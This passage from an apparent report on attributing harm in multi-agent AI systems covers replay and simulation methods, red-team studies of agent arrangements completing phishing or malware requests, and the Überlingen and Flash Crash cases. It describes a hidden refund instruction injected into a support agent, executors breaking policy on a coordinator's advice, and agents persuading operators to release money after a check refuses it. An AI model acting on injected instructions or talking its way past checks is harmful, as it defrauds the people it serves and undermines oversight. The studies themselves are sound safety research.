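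Tools cause a similar problem. Exchange rates and stock levels will have changed since the incident, so a tool that uses live data gives the agent different facts. Replaying the recorded answers works only until the agent asks something new. *Replayable Financial Agents* recommends either using a frozen copy of the whole environment or stating a rule for questions that the record doesn't cover. It also recommends resetting the environment before every replay. Otherwise, if the first replay marks an invoice as paid, the second finds nothing to pay. Tools that act on the real world need substitutes, and Shah's method leaves such tools out.

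In a system with several owners, some of the agents are part of this changed outside world. An investigator at the operator's company can replay the messages another company's coordinator sent, but can't find out how that coordinator would have replied to a refusal unless its owner runs it again.

### The copies that agreed with each other

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also tested how faithfully a saved state reproduces a run when no language model is involved. A fixed program chose every action in a simulated task whose tools failed at random, in either 5 or 20 per cent of calls. They saved 24 states partway through runs and restored each one in five copies. They used a hash to confirm that the restored states were identical to the saved ones.

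The five copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the live run in 9 of them when tools failed 5 per cent of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time.

The copies differed from the live run because of how computers produce random numbers. A seed selects a long fixed sequence, and the program takes the next number whenever it needs one. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a state, the live run had already used part of its sequence, but the saved state didn't include its position. Every copy therefore started again from the first number, so all five had tool failures at the same points as each other but at different points from the live run. Once the researchers also saved and restored this position, no copy differed from the live run at either failure rate.

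They chose the states to cover combinations of task settings, so 9 in 24 doesn't estimate how often other systems have this fault. They also chose which of two seeding methods to treat as the main test after seeing both sets of results, and the other method gave 18 and 24. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the exact counts.

The final result of the task was the same in every copy because the program retried each failed tool until it worked. The replay would have looked perfect to anyone who compared only the outcomes. Nobody has yet measured whether such small differences change what language-model agents do, but an agent that gives up after one failed call would be more sensitive to them than a program that retries up to ten times.

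In a second environment, the researchers tried to restore a run by copying its old database files back. This had no effect because the software was still using the databases it held in memory. The software raised no error, and the researchers noticed the failure only because they compared the restored data with the saved data.

### What a replay certificate has to show

Pakhomov and Nijkamp conclude that nobody should make causal claims from replays without a replay certificate, a measured rate at which unchanged replays agree with the original run. The 24-state test shows that replays must be compared with the live run itself or with a run rebuilt separately by re-executing the recorded steps, which agreed with the live run in all 24 states. Agreement among restored copies proves little, because they may all share the same fault.

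The certificate must also suit the claim. If the claim is about what would have happened in one particular run, unchanged replays must match the original step for step. If it is about rates, the harm rate among unchanged replays must be within a set margin of the live system's rate, and the investigator should choose that margin before seeing the results. When harm follows in about 40 per cent of runs, a comparison of 50 live runs with 50 replays has an uncertainty of plus or minus 19 percentage points, so an error of 10 points in the replays would probably go unnoticed. Reducing the uncertainty to 5 points takes about 740 runs of each kind.

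To estimate how often the live system causes harm, the investigator needs records of many similar runs, including the harmless ones, because the incident happened only once. The investigator then has to replay each run unchanged from its starting point. If 8 per cent of the recorded runs ended in harm but 25 per cent of their replays do, something in the restored system differs from the live one.

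Unchanged replays of the incident are still necessary. If both groups of replays start from the same slightly faulty restoration, the comparison between them is fair, but it applies to a slightly different incident. The certificate connects the comparison to the incident under investigation.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no certificate in any of the replay methods they reviewed, including the replays that produced the labels in Who&When Pro. Luan and colleagues' figure of 81 per cent comes close to one because it measures agreement between unchanged replays and the original runs, but it compares only the failures, not the steps that led to them.

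### Replays that look for a decisive step

Most replay methods try to improve on attribution tools that only read a trace. In Shah's example, a customer-support agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. In the log, the step that issued the refund appears to be the cause, but it only carried out the decision made in the step before.

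Causal Agent Replay tests each step by keeping all earlier steps fixed, having the same model choose again at that step, and continuing the run to the end, many times over. It measures the step's effect as the fall in the share of bad outcomes. But a new choice at one step also leads to new choices at all later ones. Suppose the agent issues the refund only half the time when it decides again. Rerunning from the harmless look-up step will then also avoid half the refunds, because the agent has to make the refund decision again afterwards.

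Shah's rule is to blame the latest step whose effect is still distinguishable from zero, which Shah calls the point of commitment. Here that step is the decision, because fresh choices at the look-up and at the decision both help, while fresh choices at the last two steps come too late. The answer depends partly on the number of replays, because with few replays a small real effect at a late step goes undetected and the rule selects a step that is too early.

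Two steps may also cause a failure only in combination, and Causal Agent Replay calculates Shapley values for such cases. In an artificial three-step model where the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong, it gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45 and the third step about 0. The values sum to 0.909, close to the correct total of 0.91. In another artificial model, the point-of-commitment rule found the step that Shah had made decisive. These tests confirm that the calculations work when the causal structure is known and the replay is perfect. Shah reports no test on real agents' failures with known causes, and no figure for how closely replayed actions match recorded ones.

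Causal Agent Replay has five kinds of change: choose the action again, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or switch to another model. None of them alters a rule between agents. Suppose the hand-off form has no field for who issued an approval, so the operator accepts false approvals nearly every time. Choosing the action again won't help at any step, and the method will find no decisive step. An investigator who gets this result should suspect something that stayed the same in every replay, such as the model, the instructions or the protocol.

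*Before the Fall* uses a related test that compares the chance of failure from a point within the run with the chance from the start. Of 25 natural failures by tool-using agents, 13 had a point from which failure had become more likely, 5 were failures from the outset, and 7 were too unstable to classify. *Before the Fall* treats failures from the outset as limits of the agent's ability. In a multi-agent system, a bad rule that applied from the first message would produce the same pattern.

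In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) work with teams in which one agent directs the others. Their tool divides a failed run into separate attempts at the task, guesses the error in each, rewrites the director's plan or an instruction to another agent, and continues the run from that point three times. The published logs of earlier benchmarks contained the agents' messages but not the state needed to resume a run, so the researchers had to produce new failures, saving the state at every step.

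The edits made 18 per cent of failed attempts succeed on the harder sets of tasks, 28 per cent on an easier set and 49 per cent on mathematics problems. On the hardest set, two thirds of the tests neither confirmed nor refuted the suspected error, often because the agents didn't carry out the changed instruction. In one case, the tool instructed a web-browsing agent to go straight to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no way to do this and scrolled down one screen. A change to a protocol feature can also fail to take effect, so an investigator who switches off a shared memory should check in the new traces that no agent read it through another route.

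A successful edit is also weaker evidence about the cause than it looks. Ma and colleagues found that several different edits could each make the same failed run succeed, and Canale and Soulis warn that an effective repair need not be at the earliest cause. A good hint may help the agents past an obstacle unrelated to the original error.

*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the result of the replay to revise the diagnosis. The method identifies a suspect step, replays the run with a correction for that error, and treats a change from failure to success as evidence for the final attribution. On four benchmarks, it located errors more accurately than other methods that used the same model. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, REFLECT also tries placebo corrections and corrections at the wrong step, which helps to distinguish a real repair from a helpful hint. But it doesn't measure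 how faithfully the replay restores the run.

### Delivering or withholding one message

*SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) isolates the effect of a single message between agents. In the main experiment, two specialist agents and a coordinator work on an office task, such as a payment or an access request, and the coordinator recommends an action to a fourth agent, the executor. Zhu generates this part once and freezes it. The executor then receives the real recommendation, no message, or a neutral placebo message in the same format.

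The executor can check the prerequisites and then act, act directly, or do nothing. Software carries out the executor's choice in two versions of the task that differ in one fact. For instance, a required approval might exist in one version and be missing in the other, risky version. Fixed rules determine whether the action broke the policy. Zhu ran each of 48 tasks five times with each of four models, for a total of 960 matched comparisons.

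| | Real message | Placebo | No message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the policy (risky version) | 21.4% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Completed the task (harmless version) | 96.5% | 65.9% | 55.9% |

The real message raised violations by 16.4 percentage points compared with the placebo (95 per cent interval 13.1 to 19.5) and by 20.3 points compared with no message. The placebo is the better comparison for measuring the effect of the message's content, because both groups receive a message. The second row explains part of the low violation rate without a message, because an executor that does nothing can't break any rules.

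In another 12 of Zhu's tasks, the executor could check the prerequisites only with instructions from the message. The real message raised safe completion from 14.6 to 88.7 per cent and lowered violations from 10 per cent to none. Zhu designed these tasks to require the message, so the size of the gain means little, but the result rules out any general claim that messages between agents are dangerous.

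A follow-up with 959 of the frozen recommendations shows that the harm came from the coordinator's advice to act directly. The executor broke the policy in 218 of the 219 cases with that advice, compared with 21 of 219 with a neutral message. When the coordinator advised checking first, the executor never broke the policy in 713 cases, compared with 39 violations with a neutral message. The same channel therefore both caused and prevented violations. This matters for the probability of necessity because the simple formula assumes that a feature never prevents the harm. Zhu designed this follow-up after seeing earlier results and calls it exploratory.

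Some of the follow-up's variations resemble protocol rules. Changing only the label that names the sender lowered violations by half a point, which could be chance. Telling the executor to treat recommendations as evidence without authority lowered violations by 9.4 points, but it also lowered completion of the harmless tasks by 17.7 points. Zhu repeated 192 of the cases twice with the same input, and the executor's action varied in 14 of them, so a single replay that ends differently is poor evidence that the change made the difference.

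Zhu lists several limits of the study. The tasks are artificial, and the executor takes one action and can't ask questions or react to results. In each team the same model wrote and received the recommendation, so the differences between models could come from worse advice or from executors that follow advice more readily. No person checked whether the scenarios were realistic or the policy labels correct. The figures measure the effect of delivering a message under these conditions, not how often deployed agents cause harm.

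*Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026) uses a similar design for agents that answer questions. Each agent first answers alone, the researchers freeze the answers, and every agent then revises its answer with or without a message from one other agent. With the five loan reviewers from earlier, this would give 20 pairs of sender and receiver and could show whose verdict sways whom. But no revision feeds into another, so the design can't show how one copied verdict leads to the next.

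### Changing a rule instead of a message

Deleting a message tests that message. Changing a protocol rule alters every later exchange that the rule governs, and often earlier ones too.

If the investigator deletes the false approval from the payment incident and the batch stays on hold in most replays, the approval was probably necessary for the loss. This doesn't show what a check at the hand-off would have done. With the check, the platform refuses the approval, and the coordinator, on receiving the refusal, may ask a second service that may also lack authority, or may persuade the operator to release the batch anyway. Agents that know about the check may attach proof from the start, or may rely on the platform and stop looking at approvals themselves.

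Removing a message from a system designed around messages is a poor substitute for testing a system designed to work without them, as Zhu's results roughly illustrate. Zhu withheld the coordinator's recommendation from the executor and, separately, replaced the whole team with a single agent that worked through the task in four passes. Neither arrangement had a recommendation, and violations were about equally rare, at 1.0 and 0.7 per cent. But the executor without its message completed 56 per cent of the harmless tasks, while the single agent completed 93 per cent. Zhu warns that the single agent also had different information and a different role, so the gap can't be attributed to the team's design alone.

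Changing a rule can also conflict with the recorded history. Suppose agents that share a memory leak a customer's medical details at step 40, and the investigator wants to know whether separate memories would have prevented it. If the replay starts at step 39 with separate memories, the agents' histories still contain passages they copied from the shared memory in steps 5 to 38. No run with separate memories could have reached that state. The details may leak again from those histories, and the investigator would then wrongly conclude that the shared memory made no difference.

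The rule therefore has to change at the first exchange it would have affected, which for a shared memory is usually the start of the run. The table shows how this reduces the part of the incident that a replay preserves.

| What changes | Where the replay starts | What it keeps from the record | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The false approval disappears | Just before its delivery | Everything earlier | That message |
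| The platform checks this one approval | Just before its delivery | Everything earlier | The rule, applied once |
| The platform checks all approvals | Before the first approval | The steps before the first approval | The rule as a protocol feature |
| Each agent has its own memory | The start of the run | The task, the starting data and the settings | The separate memories as a protocol feature |

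Once the agents run live, they soon depart from the recorded path, even if nothing has been changed. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-ran conversations with the hosted model, 52 of 56 calls no longer followed the recorded sequence. An investigator who changes a rule can't expect the recorded replies to fit for any longer than that, so the other agents, the tools and any simulated customers must all be able to respond to situations that never arose in the incident.

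Replay is thus best suited to features that first operate late in a run. If the false approval was the first approval of the day, a replay can keep everything before it and still test the check as a standing rule. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) provides a tool that lets a developer keep chosen replies from the record and run the rest live with new code. This suits a check at a hand-off, which is usually a piece of code. In six recorded failures, the tool's tests failed with the faulty code and passed with the repaired code. The models' replies were simulated, however, so the tests show that a new check can stop a recorded error, but not how real agents would react to being stopped. For debates between agents, *Introspecter* describes a tool that can alter an agent's state partway through and re-run the rest, under either of two debate protocols.

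### A hundred replays of one payment

Suppose an investigator replays the payment incident 100 times, starting just before the first approval. In 50 replays, the operator may act on any approval, as in the original incident. In the other 50, the platform rejects any approval that lacks proof of the sender's authority. The investigator runs the two kinds in random order so that any change in the vendor's service during the day affects both alike.

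| | Harm | No harm | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any approval accepted | 20 | 30 | 0.40 |
| Proof of authority required | 5 | 45 | 0.10 |

The difference is 0.30. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary between repetitions of the whole test, is

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 50 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 50) ≈ 0.081

and 1.96 times this is about 0.16. The 95 per cent interval therefore runs from about 0.14 to 0.46. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the feature's effect on the harm rate could be half as large as it seems, or half as large again.

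Thirty of the 50 unchanged replays ended well without the check. If the investigator had skipped those replays and compared the 5 harms in 50 replays with the check to the original run, which ended in harm, the check would have seemed to prevent 90 per cent of the harm.

The probability of necessity for the original loss is at least 0.75, as in the earlier example with the same harm rates. The investigator decided which replays had the feature, so confounding among them is not a concern. But there were few replays, and the 95 per cent interval for this minimum runs from about 0.39 to 0.90. Because the interval includes values below one half, the replays don't yet show that the loss would more likely than not have been avoided without the feature. With 200 replays in each group and the same harm rates, the interval would run from about 0.61 to 0.84.

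These results apply to the original incident only to the extent that the unchanged replays resemble it. The harm in the original incident is little evidence that they do, because one harmful run is compatible with a harm rate of 0.05 or 0.90 as well as 0.40. The investigator should read the 20 harmful replays as well as count them. If only 12 lost the money through a false approval and the other 8 lost it through something else, such as a mistyped account number, the 0.40 rate includes failures different from the one under investigation.

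The result does not rule out the operator as a cause either. Another 50 replays, in which the protocol still accepts any approval but a more careful model replaces the operator, might also end in 5 harms. The operator and the protocol feature would then both pass the but-for test.

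## Simulating the system with and without the feature

Every replay of the payment incident begins with a batch that is about to receive a false approval. The replays can show that a check on the sender's authority prevents losses from that point on, but not how often false approvals arise or how agents across the platform would behave after weeks of working with the check. A simulation can address both questions because it starts from ordinary conditions and runs a rebuilt version of the whole system, but its results depend on how well the investigator has rebuilt it.

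### When simulation replaces replay

Some features act on all the agents at once. If a marketplace held back every offer for a minute, sellers would price differently and buyers would have different offers to compare, so altering one recorded purchase would not show the delay's effect. Researchers have simulated the stock market crash of 2010 for this reason.

Simulation is also the fallback when nobody can restore the run, for instance because a vendor has withdrawn the language model or another company owns half the agents. It requires only the rules, a substitute for each missing agent, and enough logs to test whether the substitutes behave like the originals.

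An operator may also want to know how often the harm will recur. In the replays without the check, 40 per cent of false approvals led to a loss. If 20 batches in every 1,000 receive a false approval, the expected number of losses is about eight per 1,000 batches. This estimate assumes that the operator agents treat other false approvals as they treated the one in the incident.

### Building the simulation and testing it

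According to Reid and colleagues, a simulation of a multi-agent system needs an environment that responds to the agents' actions, the agents themselves, the infrastructure that connects them, and controls such as access limits and monitoring. The environment is artificial, but the agents can be real ones, with the same language model, prompts and tools as in deployment. A small change in a prompt or one additional tool can in effect produce a different agent. The investigator should also write the rules so that the suspected feature can be switched off without changing anything else.

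The investigator then fits the simulation to the logs. Suppose the logs contain 20 false approvals per 1,000 batches, and operators released the money in eight of those cases. The investigator adjusts the simulated services and their descriptions until the simulation produces about the same numbers.

That match proves little, because the investigator adjusted the simulation to achieve it. A better test is whether the simulation reproduces facts not used in the fitting, such as the number of messages per batch, the share of batches put on hold, or a few months of logs set aside beforehand. If the simulation spreads losses evenly over the month, but half of the real losses fell in the last two days, the simulation is missing something, perhaps the long queue of batches at the end of each month. A check that slows every batch could then affect the real platform differently from the simulated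 one.

Once the simulation passes such tests, the investigator runs it many times with the feature and many times without. Rare harms are difficult to study this way, because even if 300 runs end without harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend introducing dangerous conditions deliberately. On the payment platform, the investigator could simulate only batches with a false approval and take the frequency of false approvals from the logs.

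Finally, the investigator varies whatever is uncertain, for example by rewording the prompts without changing their meaning, and checks whether the difference between the versions with and without the feature remains. Detailed simulations need this check too because, as Reid and colleagues point out, a complex simulation can look realistic in general and still be hard to match to a particular deployment.

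They also suggest multiplying a simulated failure rate by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less well tested. This helps predict how often a harm will recur but doesn't affect attribution. If the true harm rates are three times the simulated ones both with and without the feature, the factor of three cancels out of the probability of necessity. Attribution goes wrong when the simulation is less accurate for one version than for the other, which is a serious risk because the logs usually cover only the version that was in use.

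### Changing how the agents are arranged

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, compared 13 arrangements of agents. They gave each arrangement requests from a malicious user, such as phishing or writing malware, and counted how often the agents completed the harmful task. They varied the agents' roles, connections and memory but kept the requests and scoring rules the same. There were 100 requests for a web browser, 160 for a coding environment and 44 for a desktop computer.

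Three of the arrangements use four specialist agents. In a star, a coordinator divides the request and gives each specialist one instruction at a time. In a chain, the specialists work in a fixed order without a coordinator. In a mesh, they pass work to each other freely. The table gives the percentage of harmful browser requests that each arrangement completed.

| Language model | Single agent | Star | Chain | Mesh | Star with shared memory |
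|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 | 31 | 16 | 7 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 9 | 37 | 21 | 20 | 41 |
| Llama 70B | 27 | 35 | 26 | 36 | 45 |

With GPT-4o, replacing the star with a mesh lowers the harm rate from 31 to 7 per cent, so the star's probability of necessity relative to the mesh is at least (31 − 7) / 31, or 0.77. With Llama 70B, the same change makes no measurable difference. With GPT-5.4, harm is so rare that 100 requests are too few to detect a difference between the arrangements. The same feature can therefore account for most of the harm in one system and no detectable part in another that differs only in its language model.

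The kind of task matters too. On coding requests with GPT-4o, the star was the safest of the three arrangements at 17.5 per cent, and the chain was the least safe at 42.5 per cent. Hagag and colleagues suggest that the chain's order of design, coding, review and testing made malicious requests look like ordinary specifications to the later agents. GPT-5.4 completed none of the harmful coding requests when it worked alone, but it completed 11.4 per cent of the harmful desktop requests.

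The evidence on shared memory is weaker. Hagag and colleagues report that it made some arrangements safer and others more dangerous, but most of these changes are small enough to be due to chance. The largest change in the table is Llama 70B's rise from 35 to 45 per cent. If we treat the runs as independent, its 95 per cent interval runs from about −3 to 23 percentage points. Comparing the results request by request might narrow the interval.

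Scoring errors add to the uncertainty. Language models judged the outcomes, and the researchers corrected the mistakes they found. In a late spot check of 10 per cent of the remaining logs, 7 per cent of the judgements were wrong. The unchecked logs probably contain similar errors, which matter little for a gap of 24 points but could account for a gap of three.

Even the clear difference between star and mesh can't be attributed to a single feature, because moving from star to mesh both removes the coordinator and lets specialists see the user's whole request. In the star, specialists receive only the coordinator's instructions. Hagag and colleagues think that seeing the request helps the mesh's agents recognise its purpose and refuse. If so, a platform could keep the star and forward the original request with every instruction. They did not test this change, and one result counts against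 it. When specialists in the star could read the full history, including the coordinator's reasoning, GPT-4o still completed 33 per cent of the requests.

Designers also have to weigh safety against useful work. With GPT-4o, the mesh completed 81 per cent of harmless browser tasks, compared with 98 per cent for the star. Adding shared memory to the mesh raised its completion rate to 98 per cent and left the harm rate at 8 per cent. On desktop requests, however, the same combination had the highest harm rate of any arrangement tested with GPT-4o, at eight requests out of 44.

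An investigator should therefore simulate an incident with the same language model, prompts and kind of task. If the vendor has withdrawn the model, the next best choice is to run several similar ones and report all the results. If the feature increases harm with some models and reduces it with others, the simulations have not shown what the feature did in the deployed system.

### Swapping one protocol for another

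Hagag and colleagues did not vary message standards such as A2A. In *ProtocolBench*, Du, Su and colleagues (2026) compared A2A, ANP, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) and Agora, a decentralised protocol. They wrote each task's workflow once and changed only the protocol, keeping the language model, prompts, hardware and workload the same.

No protocol was best at everything. A2A had the highest success score on questions about documents, 9.29 against 5.25 for ACP. On a queue of 1,000 requests, ACP took 40 minutes and Agora took 55. Another test shut down three of eight agents every two minutes. With A2A, the agents then found answers to 14.6 per cent of queries, down from 14.7 per cent before the failures. With Agora, the share fell from 14.9 to 12.1 per cent.

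These are mostly measures of performance and recovery, so they provide little direct evidence about harm. The exception is a test with medical questions, in which Du and colleagues tried to intercept messages and weaken their encryption. ANP and Agora protected against both in their recommended configurations, but A2A and ACP needed additional security layers. The test shows which protocols are vulnerable, but not how often patients' data would leak as a result.

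These results don't show which feature of a protocol made the difference, and neither does the comparison of A2A and ANP in Agent-Canary-Mas. Du and colleagues did rule out Agora's message format as the reason for its slowness. Agora's average response took 3.5 seconds longer than ACP's, but with four agents, encoding and decoding a message in Agora's format took only four milliseconds. The format could explain the delay only if each request involved hundreds of messages. The cause is more likely how Agora handles sessions, retries or queues. Testing that would require changing one of these within Agora and leaving the rest of the protocol alone.

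Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Coordination Becomes a Threat*, made a narrower change of this kind by adding a gate that verifies claims before robots controlled by language models act on them. Violations fell from 70.0 to 36.6 per cent.

### The order in which offers arrive

A feature can also do damage without an attacker. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) describes a simulated market developed at Microsoft with artificial customers and businesses. A customer's agent searches for a restaurant or a contractor, exchanges messages with the businesses' agents, receives offers and pays for one.

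Customers' agents chose the first offer they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the language model and the kind of business. The paper's headline figure is a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the first business to respond, but the advantage was smaller in some conditions. For example, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, it chose the first offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent, a ratio of 4.5.

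The market delivers each offer as soon as a business sends it and lets the customer's agent pay immediately, which may contribute to the bias. Bansal and colleagues did not run a version that holds the offers until a deadline and delivers them together, so their result shows how agents behave under the existing rule but not how much of the bias the rule causes.

In another of their tests, three identical businesses appeared together in a list of search results. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each of them about equally often, but the much smaller Qwen3-4B chose the third in 57 per cent of restaurant searches and 67 per cent of contractor searches. This suggests that delivering offers together might remove the bias in some language models and create a different one in others.

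Bansal and colleagues varied the number of search results and measured the effect on consumer welfare, the value of what customers received minus what they paid. In the larger restaurant market, going from three results to 100 reduced welfare by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. They suspect that a long list leads agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose offers then arrive early and get accepted. If so, the harm comes from the combination of a long list and immediate delivery of offers. Testing this would take four versions of the market, combining a short or long list with offers delivered singly or together.

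The simulated businesses and customers do not learn from earlier sales. In a real market, businesses would soon discover that fast replies win customers and might spend money on speed instead of quality. The simulation can't show how large that shift would be.

### The Überlingen collision

In one aviation case, simulation contributed to a change in the rules machines use to coordinate. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both jets carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. When two aircraft with TCAS approach each other, their units exchange signals so that one advises a climb and the other a descent.

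The German investigators' *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004) reconstructs the last minute from flight data, cockpit recordings, stored TCAS data, radio traffic and radar.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The air traffic controller in Zurich starts instructing the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb, just as the Tupolev's crew begins to descend |
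| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent by radio |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The recordings rule out the possibility that the Tupolev's crew missed the advice, because the copilot said aloud that TCAS was advising a climb. The pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The recordings also show that TCAS gave the two crews different advice, and that the Boeing's crew began to follow theirs within about two seconds.

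Human instructions were therefore part of the cause. The controller noticed the conflict too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart, and his instruction contradicted the advice TCAS gave seven seconds later. He was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice his employer had tolerated for years. His main telephone line was out of service, and his seven calls to another airport had failed because of a fault in the backup.

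The BFU names the controller's late instruction and the crew's decision to follow it against TCAS as the immediate causes. It also blames the way TCAS was introduced into aviation, under incomplete and partly contradictory rules. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that national regulators and equipment manufacturers had interpreted the international rules differently. The crew had two sources of instructions and no consistent rule about which took priority. The controller's equipment did not show him the TCAS advice, and the Boeing's radio report came only 13 seconds before the collision.

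We can't tell from the recordings alone what would have happened otherwise, as a rough calculation from the BFU's figures shows. Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet when TCAS advised them to separate. If the Tupolev had stayed level and the Boeing had descended exactly as recorded, the Boeing would have passed 1,110 feet below. But TCAS might not have advised the Boeing to descend faster if the Tupolev had stayed level. The Boeing took 12 seconds to reach a descent rate of 1,500 feet a minute. If it had kept to that rate for the remaining 22 seconds, it would have descended only about 700 feet in all. The same method gives about 1,010 feet for the Boeing's actual descent, fairly close to the recorded 1,110. The aircraft would still have missed each other, but probably by much less than 1,110 feet.

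The protocol feature at issue is the rule for when TCAS reverses its advice. Suppose that at 21:35:10 TCAS had advised the Boeing to climb and the Tupolev to descend, instead of advising the Boeing to descend faster. The Tupolev's advice would then have agreed with the controller's instruction. Even if the Boeing had only levelled off over the next ten seconds, it would have been about 800 feet above the Tupolev when their paths crossed.

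Somebody has to run the programs in TCAS to find out whether they would have ordered a reversal in time, because this arithmetic can't show that. Version 7, which both aircraft carried, could reverse its advice but often failed to when two aircraft moved in the same direction and stayed close in height. Before the accident, the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol had proposed a change to the reversal rule. In Eurocontrol's simulation of the Überlingen encounter, the changed rule would have prevented the collision, provided that the Boeing's crew followed the new advice and the Tupolev kept descending.

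Reversing advice partway through an encounter could also cause a collision between aircraft that would otherwise have passed safely, so one accident was not enough to justify changing every unit. Engineers ran the old and new rules on large sets of simulated encounters based on radar records, varying their assumptions about how pilots respond. The result was version 7.1, which checks whether an aircraft is following its advice and, if it isn't, can reverse the advice to both aircraft. The European Union made it compulsory on existing airliners from December 2015. International rules now also require pilots to follow TCAS when a controller contradicts it. Either change could have prevented the collision, but the reversal rule still helps when a crew disobeys.

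### Many simulations fit one incident

The main objection to using simulation for attribution is that many different simulations can reproduce the same incident. Simulations that match everything in the logs can still produce different results when the feature is removed.

The payment platform's logs record 20 false approvals and eight losses per 1,000 batches. Two investigators each build a simulation that matches these figures exactly. When they switch on the check, both simulated platforms refuse all 20 falsely approved batches. In the first simulation, coordinators persuade the operator to release the money anyway in 5 per cent of refused batches, so one loss remains. In the second, they succeed in 35 per cent, so seven losses remain. The probability of necessity for the missing check is 0.875 in the first simulation and 0.125 in the second. The investigators can't tell from the logs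 which simulation is right, because the platform had no check and so recorded no refusals of this kind.

Other evidence can help, though more fitting to the same log data can't. The logs may include batches that an authorised service refused for ordinary reasons, which would show how coordinators react to a refusal. The investigator can also test the uncertain step by itself. Suppose the real coordinator and operator agents receive a refusal 200 times in a test environment, and the operator releases the money 12 times. The rate is 6 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly 3 to 10 per cent. This rules out the second simulation and puts the probability of necessity between about 0.75 and 0.93, if the platform's other rates are correct.

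An investigator who uses real agents also has to invent less than one who simulates everything with equations, because the investigator doesn't choose how the language model replies. The objection then applies mainly to the environment, including the simulated customers and any agents that belong to other companies. It applies fully again if the original language model is no longer available.

An investigator doesn't always have to find the one correct simulation. If every version that passes the tests on unused facts shows a large effect, the conclusion doesn't depend on choosing between them. If the versions disagree, the investigator should report the whole range of results and the assumption that causes the disagreement.

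The investigator decides which simulations to try, and a critic can object to that. To limit the investigator's discretion, the party that disputes the finding could submit its own simulation, which would have to reproduce the same unused facts. Competing accounts of Überlingen show how much the choice of scope matters. *Final Report*, a review from the University of Glasgow, starts from the BFU's reconstruction but examines more closely what influenced the controller and his contact with neighbouring centres. A simulation of the last 36 seconds, from the first advice to climb or descend, could not test any of those influences, because they had already taken effect.

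A range of simulations can also leave out the behaviour that matters most. If engineers had tested TCAS only with crews that always obeyed it, they would have seen little reason to change the reversal rule, even if the simulated flights had matched the radar records perfectly.

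## The Flash Crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices, already down about 4 per cent, fell another 5 to 6 per cent in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Programs with fixed rules did much of the trading, so the Flash Crash is an early case of harm from agents interacting through a shared protocol. The records were unusually good because the regulator could identify the account behind every trade in the market where the fall began. Researchers still disagree about whether to blame one seller, the fastest traders, a man in London who placed fake orders, or the rules of the markets.

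*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official account by the staffs of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes two kinds of harm. Over 98 per cent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. sold within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price, so most people who sold in those minutes lost a few per cent by not waiting. But more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, took place at least 60 per cent away from the 2:40 price, some at a cent or less and others at up to $100,000.

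After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry's own regulator agreed to cancel all the trades in that second group, but let trades with smaller price errors stand. Berman (2010), an SEC official, reports in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, a speech about the investigation, that Procter & Gamble was down 36 per cent at its lowest, well short of the 60 per cent needed for a cancellation.

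### Futures, market makers and stub quotes

The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies and trades on a single exchange in Chicago. Its holder gains or loses $50 for each point the index rises or falls, and one contract was worth about $50,000 at the time. Investors use it to bet on the whole market, or to insure against a fall, without trading 500 separate stocks.

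Shares trade on many exchanges, as does SPY, a fund that tracks the same index as the E-mini. When the E-mini becomes cheaper than SPY, firms known as arbitrageurs buy the E-mini and sell SPY or the shares in the index. Their trades keep the prices close together, so a fall in the E-mini's price in Chicago soon lowers share prices in New York.

A market maker is a firm that offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the gap between its two prices. On the share exchanges, market makers had to quote both prices continuously, but they could choose prices far from the market price. A firm that didn't want to trade could meet this requirement with a stub quote, a placeholder such as an offer to buy at one cent or to sell at $100,000. Nobody expected to trade at those prices, but a market order, an instruction to trade at the best price available, will match a stub quote if no other offer is left.

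The E-mini had no market makers with such duties, but it did have an automatic pause. According to *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the exchange's software stopped trading for five seconds if a chain of automatic orders was about to move the price by more than six index points, or roughly 0.6 per cent. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and the market then reopened with an auction.

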